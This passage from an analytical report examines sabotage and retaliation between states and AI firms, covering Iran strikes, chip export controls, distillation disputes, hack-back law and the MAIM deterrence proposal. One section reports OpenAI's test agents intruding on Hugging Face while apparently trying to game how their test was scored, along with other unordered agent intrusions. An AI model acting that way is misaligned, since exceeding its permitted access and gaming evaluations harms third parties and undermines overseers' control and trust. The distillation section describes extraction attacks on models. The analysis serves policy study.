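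Iran's retaliation grew with the scale of the attacks. In June 2025, it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The 2026 attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 other senior figures. Iran responded by firing on Israel and Arab states and by halting tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried almost a fifth of the world's oil exports, according to Bulin in *Reuters*. The fighting eased in April, but in November American aircraft were still bombing Iranian launch sites, and Bahrain was still intercepting Iranian drones.

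American intelligence agencies concluded in July 2026 that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, they thought Iran believed it better understood the limits of American pressure, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). This resembles what Schram calls predictability, in which a state loses some of its influence once its rival better understands how much that state can do.

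### Iraq in 2003 and the choice of targets

In March 2003, the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely to eliminate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes that it believed Iraq was hiding. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, so there was no nuclear investment for the invasion to reduce. The occupying forces faced years of insurgency. The United States had one of the world's largest intelligence services, yet it made the kind of error that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts.

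An attack can also influence governments other than its target. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had halted its work on warheads in autumn 2003. Fear of invasion may have contributed to both decisions. North Korea continued its programme and tested a bomb in 2006.

States don't choose which programmes to attack at random, so it is difficult to compare the ones they attacked with the ones they left alone. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise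 act aggressively.

A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the strongest predictors of an attack, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. In 2020, other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same result, which confirms the calculation. But the study explains why states attack, so it can't show how an attack changes the target's later spending.

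Its findings suggest how simply comparing governments that were attacked with those that weren't could mislead. Suppose that determined governments increase their nuclear spending by 50% over five years whether or not anyone attacks them, and that hesitant governments increase theirs by 10%. If attackers strike only the determined ones, attacks will seem to raise spending growth by 40 percentage points even though they have no effect. The Osirak raid is better evidence of backlash because Iraq's policy changed within months.

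Selection can also make attacks look more effective and less dangerous than they would usually be. Osirak and al-Kibar were single buildings above ground, and neither reactor was running, so Israel could destroy them without spreading much radiation. Nearly all the programmes that states have bombed belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against both attacks. The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is therefore weak evidence about nuclear retaliation.

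### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

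Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes took two of them offline. If each zone were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would be down together only about 0.03% of the time. That estimate doesn't apply when an enemy attacks several zones on the same day, because the failures are no longer independent.

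About 60 Amazon services went down after Iran's missile strikes on Dubai, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and the outage affected banks and payment companies. Amazon said repairs would take a long time and conditions in the region remained unpredictable. Iran and the United States were already at war, so it is hard to identify any American retaliation specifically for these strikes.

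Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Its wider attacks on the Emirates were retaliation for the American and Israeli strikes. The American military runs software on Amazon's cloud, including an unclassified version of Claude, an AI model from the American developer Anthropic. The military has not disclosed whether Iran's strikes disrupted its systems.

AI development was probably not the target. These sites provided ordinary cloud services to businesses in the region, and there is no public evidence that any developer lost a training run or a model. Iran later threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates, which OpenAI and its partners are building for AI. Attacking that site would harm an AI developer more directly, but Iran might still choose it mainly because it is valuable, American-backed and within range.

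### Chip export controls

The United States has been slowing China's AI development without violence since October 2022, when it began requiring a government licence to export AI chips above certain performance levels to China. The rules also cover many chips made elsewhere, because their manufacturers rely on American technology, and separate controls limit China's access to chipmaking machines. Unlike covert sabotage, the controls are publicly attributed to the United States. In the earlier models, they raise the cost of each unit of China's effort.

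In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on exporting the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, to China. It now considers each export licence application separately, where before it presumed refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. More advanced Nvidia chips remain banned.

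Few of the H200s have reached their buyers. China restricted imports to encourage its companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November, it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

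The United States also moved that month to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres abroad. New rules require licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented chips abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). How much capacity China loses will depend on enforcement.

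#### China's counter-controls

China has responded by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for wider chip controls and reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China's export controls, including those on rare earths, helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war.

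The two countries then reached a truce, with a tacit understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. This works like the repeated game in the discussion of Root's models, where each side holds back because it expects cheating to bring lasting punishment. Neither side has fully kept to the truce. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below earlier levels in November 2026, and the American rules on rented chips took effect that month.

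China threatened countermeasures against the new rules, but on 24 November it extended the pause in its mineral ban to 27 January 2027. A separate pause on additional rare-earth controls was due to end on 10 January. Hindustan Times reported in *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that a researcher at China's commerce ministry said China was being patient and still had many options. Retaliation would have endangered the truce as China's leader, Xi Jinping, was preparing for an important party congress.

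Mineral controls can also encourage the other side to invest in alternatives, because customers have more reason to pay for them each time China uses its near-monopoly. In November 2026, President Trump promoted agreements with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on any single foreign supplier of minerals.

#### Effects on Chinese investment

The chip controls have probably increased China's investment in its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on AI chips after 2022, and that Huawei made significant progress. American officials apparently took this seriously, since they allowed H200 sales partly to slow China's push for independence. China's refusal to let most of those chips in suggests that it also expected imports to slow that push.

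Government funding suggests the same thing. China's main national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. But the first two rounds preceded the 2022 controls, although by the second the United States had already restricted sales to some Chinese companies, including Huawei. China would probably have increased its spending somewhat without any controls, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the growth the controls caused.

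Nvidia's sales are another imperfect measure. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024. Sales to China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but sales elsewhere grew much faster. Chinese companies were still buying large amounts of American technology while their government paid for alternatives.

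Investors expected the November 2026 rules to affect chipmakers and AI developers differently. The day after the announcement, shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% respectively. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the expectation is reasonable, because controls can increase investment in domestic chips while leaving developers with less computing capacity for years. American officials could consider that outcome a success if they want to slow Chinese AI now, or a failure if they want China to remain dependent on American chips.

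### The models and the record

Iraq after Osirak, Iran after the sabotage at Natanz and China under chip controls all fit the warning that limited attacks can raise a determined rival's investment. Each moved towards production that was harder to attack or cut off. They resemble the example of a rival that builds extra capacity to replace what it expects to lose, except that they also changed their methods. Syria is the main exception to this pattern.

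Schram's account of hassling only partly fits Iran. Years of sabotage probably slowed Iran's programme, and full-scale war did not follow until much later. But the attacks also gave Iran reasons to move facilities underground and exclude inspectors, which hid some of the investment that the declining state in Schram's model needs to observe. The June 2025 strikes set the programme back about six months by the American estimate, and the same countries were at war again eight months later.

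Uncertainty about the attacker, which is central to the models of attribution, mattered less in these cases. Iraq and Syria knew or could easily guess who had bombed them, and export controls are public. The source of Stuxnet was less clear, but Iran suspected the United States and Israel and built up its own cyber forces without waiting for conclusive proof.

AI projects differ from these nuclear programmes in ways that change what an attack would achieve.

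| | Nuclear programmes in these cases | Frontier AI projects | Consequence for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One reactor or a few enrichment plants | Many data centres, often in several countries | Destroying one site may cause little delay |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies | Losses may scare off investors, or a government may step in and pay |
| What survives | Enriched uranium, which the owner can move but not copy | Model weights, which the owner can copy | Destroying a building need not destroy the finished system |
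| The target's weapons | Usually not nuclear | The United States and China both have nuclear weapons | Open attack carries a risk of nuclear war |

Iran kept its uranium after losing its main enrichment plants, but it still needs centrifuges to turn that uranium into bomb material. An AI developer that lost its data centres but kept its model's weights could still run the model on any suitable chips, though it might have to replace the data centres to train a successor.

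Private ownership of an AI project could make an attack on it more effective than the attacks on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programmes were, unless the attack persuaded a government that the project was vital to national security.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor precedent for an attack on an American or Chinese data centre, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Israel could expect Iraq's response to be bearable, but neither the United States nor China could safely assume that about the other's. US export controls on chips are a closer precedent, because they are an attempt by one nuclear power to slow another's AI development. So far, the two sides have limited their retaliation to trade measures.

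## Firms: access denial, intrusions and the limits on retaliation

A company has fewer ways to retaliate than a government, which can answer a rival's trade measures with its own. The company can refuse to supply a rival, sue it or complain to a government, but in most countries damaging the rival's computers is a crime, even in reply to an attack. Economists have studied sabotage between competitors for decades, mostly among employees who want the same promotion.

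### Sabotage in a contest for a prize

The labour economist Edward Lazear set out the basic model in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). Two workers compete for a promotion that goes to whoever produces more. Each can improve their chances by working harder or by sabotaging the other's work. A wider gap between the winner's pay and the loser's makes both more rewarding, so effort and sabotage rise together. Lazear concluded that an employer whose workers can sabotage one another may do better to pay them more equally.

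The same reasoning applies to two AI developers in a contest whose winner earns $1 billion more than the loser. The firms start with even chances, and each unit of effort or sabotage adds one percentage point to a firm's chance of winning, which is worth $10 million. An amount *e* of effort costs *e*²/2 million dollars, and an amount *s* of sabotage costs *s*² million. Each firm adds effort and sabotage until the next unit of either would cost $10 million, which happens at 10 units of effort and 5 of sabotage. Because both firms do this, their chances remain even, but each has spent $25 million on sabotage and lost half of what its own effort produced to its rival's sabotage. If the gap doubles to $2 billion, effort rises to 20 units and sabotage to 10.

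Courts and customers punish firms that are caught, which reduces sabotage. Suppose each unit of sabotage also costs a firm an expected $6 million in damages, fines and lost business. With a gap of $1 billion, sabotage falls from 5 units to 2, and effort stays at 10. With a gap of $600 million or less, sabotage stops. But with a gap of $2 billion, each firm still buys 7 units. Penalties that work in ordinary markets may be too weak if developers believe that the first to reach AGI will take nearly everything. Fines are even less of a deterrent to a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses.

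In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, participants worked harder and sabotaged more when the gap between prizes was larger, as Lazear predicted. They sabotaged less when the instructions called it sabotage. The survey *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) discusses contests with more than two contestants. If one of three contestants sabotages the leader, lowering the leader's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, and the other two split those points equally, the saboteur gains only 3. Each of the two would therefore rather let the other do it, just as countries that fear the same enemy leave the raids to one another.

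The contestants in Lazear's model interact only as competitors, but AI developers also buy from each other, sell to each other's customers and rent each other's data centres. A firm can therefore put pressure on a rival by ending a contract.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI, and OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years. SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, and in August 2026 it completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

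The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was cancelling because it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

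The threatened harm was modest. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor users' traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Developers could also have kept using those models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

The cutoff never took place. On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had most wanted to control. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's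 *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

OpenAI may have used the deadline to get better terms, or it may have decided that leaving would hurt it too much. The public record fits both explanations. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the company never explained its change of mind, and repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch about both companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public. SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion, and perhaps to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

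Whatever the motive, withdrawing access is less likely than sabotage to lead to escalation. SpaceX knew who was responsible and why, had more than ten weeks to respond, and could get the models back by negotiating. American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, although a dominant firm that cuts off a rival may face a lawsuit. If the cutoff had gone ahead, SpaceX would have had more reason to invest in Grok, much as Chinese companies invested in their own chips under export controls. But only 5% of traffic was at stake, so the effect would probably have been small.

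### Distillation and the accused firms' replies

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* acknowledges. Disputes arise when a developer distills a rival's model without permission. This is closer to theft than to sabotage, because the copier saves time and money while the victim keeps a working model but loses some of its lead. It is also hard to stop, because the copier needs only the answers that the victim sells to its customers.

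American developers made a series of accusations in 2026, and the later ones included figures. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee.

| Month in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
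| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks through 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese developers | More than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone from May to July |
| September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users, going back to July |

The June figures appear in CyberScoop. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September claims. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It attributes another 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

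A company that sells access to its model sees every request, so it has better evidence than most victims of cyberattacks. Anthropic traced Moonshot's first campaign to the company by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched its requests to that model within 24 hours. If accurate, this account leaves little doubt about who was responsible, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

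The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model gained from them. The supposed victim may also be unsure at first whether its model was distilled. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI did accuse Moonshot of distillation on 30 September.

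Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected the American accusations and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June claim for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when the article appeared. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven developers.

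Anthropic's own conduct has weakened its moral case. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement doesn't affect whether Moonshot or Alibaba did what Anthropic claims. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more in judging the accusations. It argued in February that distillation undermines American export controls and called for "rapid, coordinated action". A company benefits if it persuades its government to restrict a competitor, even if its accusation is exaggerated, so officials have good reason to ask for the records before they act.

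No court has ruled on these claims. As IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out, they mainly concern breaches of service agreements. OpenAI, for example, generally forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Suing a customer for breach is practical when both companies are American, but a judgment against a Chinese developer would be much harder to enforce if the developer had few assets in the United States.

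#### Defences that move the problem elsewhere

Anthropic relied mainly on denial. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, tightened limits on suspicious users and added a filter to stop customers extracting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's estimate that these defences reduced distillation by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

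These defences also cost money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and that its filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even an error rate that low can matter when distillers are rare. If 1,000 of every million requests come from distillers, a filter that stops 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest will block 950 requests from distillers and 999 from honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers but occasionally bills an innocent customer. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

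Some distillers apparently switched targets. Anthropic says that Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model, found the safeguards too effective, and moved to an older Claude model and one from another developer. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser. Its sources were anonymous, and IBTimes UK found no published technical evidence for the claim. If the report is true, it is a clear example of what Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model of terrorism predicts, which is that one target's defences divert attacks to another. Anthropic's defences would then have given OpenAI more reason to defend itself.

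#### Governments take up the complaint

American agencies have supported the firms with publicity and diplomacy. The State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. Five of the six companies were also on Anthropic's list, though the agencies may have drawn on the American firms' own records.

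Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plans would worry Chinese developers. Publicity has little effect on a company that has already denied the charge and whose customers are happy with a cheap model. The agencies could do more by helping developers share information about fraudulent accounts, so that when one company bans a distiller, others can recognise it.

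### Intrusions that nobody ordered

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for other developers. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often using other software, without a person approving each step. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Other intrusions took longer to become known.

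| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
| An agent opens files on a Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later |
| Intrusions by Google's Gemini | May | Confirmation came in September |

None of these incidents was reported as deliberate sabotage of a competitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a target.

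There are no reports that the victims counterattacked. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and published a technical report on the attack. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published its own findings alongside METR's. According to Axios, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Later that month, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models.

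#### Who did it, and did they mean to?

Most models of imperfect attribution assume that the attacker knows what it has done, but in July OpenAI did not know what it had done for a week. If Hugging Face had wanted to retaliate on the day it disclosed the attack, it would have had to choose a target four days before OpenAI identified itself as responsible. The Medicare case is worse, because Australia had no chance to respond for nearly three months.

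Attribution is also getting harder in general. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says this no longer works because AI gives individuals abilities that only large teams used to have. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one of the criminal cases, the intruder stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A victim that traced those attacks to the key could have blamed the company it was stolen from.

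Investigators could correctly identify the source of an attack without knowing whether anyone intended it. Suppose an American developer's agents enter a Chinese developer's servers during a test and interrupt a training run. Chinese investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to the American company but mistake it for sabotage ordered by Washington. More accurate tracing wouldn't correct this mistake and might make them more confident in it. To correct it, they would need the American company's internal records or a report from investigators whom both sides trusted.

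The incidents also make it easier for a firm that deliberately sabotaged a rival to convincingly blame a malfunctioning agent. Prompt disclosure and outside investigation make an honest explanation easier to believe, but Chinese and American developers might not trust investigators from each other's countries.

### The law on striking back

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately. It has no exception for victims who hack their attackers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to take "defensive measures" on their own networks, but excluded measures that damage other people's systems or enter them without permission. The Justice Department advises victims not to try to access or damage a computer that seems to have been used against them.

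A company may still block intruders, ban customers, leave decoy files on its own network and collect evidence for the police. It can also sue, as Microsoft has often done to obtain court orders to seize internet domains used by criminals and foreign spies. These seizures do real damage to an attacker's operations, but a judge has to approve them first.

Some American politicians want to allow more. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims act outside their own networks to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack, after notifying the FBI. It never passed. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president commission private parties to act against foreign criminal groups, much as governments once licensed privateers to seize enemy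 ships. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but a strategy can't override a criminal statute. Neither Schweikert's bill nor the strategy is about commercial rivals, and Congress would have to pass a much broader law before OpenAI could legally hack Moonshot over distillation.

Other countries have similar rules. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 bans unauthorised access, with no exception for retaliation. In December 2025, a British minister said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who search for security flaws, but it would not cover counterattacks. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to make intentional unauthorised access a crime. Japan passed a law in 2025 that allows active measures against servers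 used in attacks, but it gives those powers to the police and the military. An American company with US government permission to strike back could therefore be breaking the law in the country where the server is located.

Private counter-hacking can harm third parties, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Anthropic's investigators describe a Russian espionage operation that took over the systems of at least three companies providing Wi-Fi to hotels in order to reach the guests. A victim that struck back at the source of the traffic could have hit those companies. Supporters of counter-hacking still make a fair point that companies see attacks first and that governments are too slow or too busy to respond to most of them.

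A company would also ignore part of the cost of retaliating. Suppose a counterattack is worth $2 million to a firm because it stops a thief, but causes an expected $5 million of harm to bystanders and to other firms hit by the next round of attacks. The firm would go ahead despite a net loss of $3 million across everyone affected. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the cheapest plan for a defender can leave some attacks undeterred. If those attacks also harm others, a government may do more good by paying for stronger defences than by permitting counterattacks.

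### Which assumptions fail for firms

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who is sure of the culprit would like to retaliate. But even when a law-abiding firm is certain, it can do no more than sue or ban the culprit, because further retaliation would expose its managers to prosecution. Where courts can't punish the culprit, as is often the case between an American and a Chinese firm, the defender has to rely mainly on denying access. This is probably why Anthropic answered distillation with filters and bans.

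A firm's government may retaliate on its behalf, but most of the models don't include the government as a player. The firm decides what to report and the government decides how to respond, and their interests can differ. A government protecting a trade truce might ignore an intrusion that badly harmed a developer, while a government looking for a reason to tighten restrictions might respond strongly to a minor one. A rival that wants to know the consequences of an attack therefore has to predict another country's politics as well as the victim's response. A developer that expects Washington to punish intruders may also spend less on keeping them out.

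Every model of attack in the earlier sections assumes that a player decides to attack. Threats can't deter an intrusion that nobody decided on, but they can make developers more careful. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on stronger controls that reduce the chance of an intrusion from 10% to 2%. If it must pay for whatever harm its agents do, the controls are worth buying when an intrusion would do more than $25 million of damage. If victims trace only half of such intrusions to their source, that threshold rises to $50 million. Better attribution would therefore help here too, by making carelessness more expensive. Because the developer holds the best evidence of what its agents did, a legal duty to report intrusions promptly might help victims more than a right to hack back.

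## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatened sabotage, and its critics

AI firms cannot lawfully attack a rival's project, but some writers expect governments to do so to ensure national survival. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

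### The case for MAIM

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. The argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. The United States and China may be only months apart today, but a country that started a recursion might turn that lead into one nobody could close. Its AI scientists and engineers could design weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces.

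A promise to use this power peacefully would not reassure rivals, which is Fearon's commitment problem with an unusually large shift in power. Rivals would also have to fear that the developer might lose control of what it built, because people would supervise little of the recursive research. Such a loss of control would endanger even the developer's allies.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think states can sabotage frontier projects fairly easily. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

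A state that wanted to stop a rival would climb an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the top of the ladder extends to attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

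The proposal includes measures to keep this standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would avoid hardening their own projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. Inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are located would gradually supplement spying.

Under MAIM, a state would attack a project before it was finished, whereas under MAD it would retaliate after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur is. That is true if sabotage reliably ruins projects. But they also say that a state can use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival realises that it was attacked, by whom and why; if it blames a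 failed training run on faulty chips, it will try again.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they build a stable regime on that behavior. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it blurs the two claims. A commenter defending the proposal beneath their essay conceded that it could have been clearer. The commenter took the recommendation to mean that governments should keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another, even if new methods would let them hide or disperse the work. Someone could accept the forecast and still reject this advice, for example because they want to defend against sabotage.

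Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, breaks the forecast into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur.

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power.
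2. If so, China attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months.
3. If China attacks, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the first premise at about 70% and the other two at about 60% each, given the premises before them. The chance that all three hold is then about 25%. If the third were only 50% likely, that chance would fall to about 21%.

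| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China acts and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 21% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 21% |

Each premise has at least a 50% chance of being true, but all of them are true together only 21% of the time. China is as likely to attack without getting its way as it is to succeed. The third row includes some wars, but also cases in which the United States withstands the attacks and continues its work in better-protected data centres.

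This way of counting leaves out the best result of deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects to be attacked, and China therefore never attacks. By Delaney's definition, the second premise would then be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney recognises that the United States might decide not to race, or at least not visibly, if it expected this sequence of events. He also notes that the premises affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

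The probabilities are personal judgements, and the first premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The CNAS study finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's. The premise is therefore probably false today, though it could quickly become true after a dramatic advance. China's military plans and intelligence priorities would be better evidence of such a change than its public statements.

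### Where to draw the line

MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the point at which a state would attack. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing the line. The state threatening to attack must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is.

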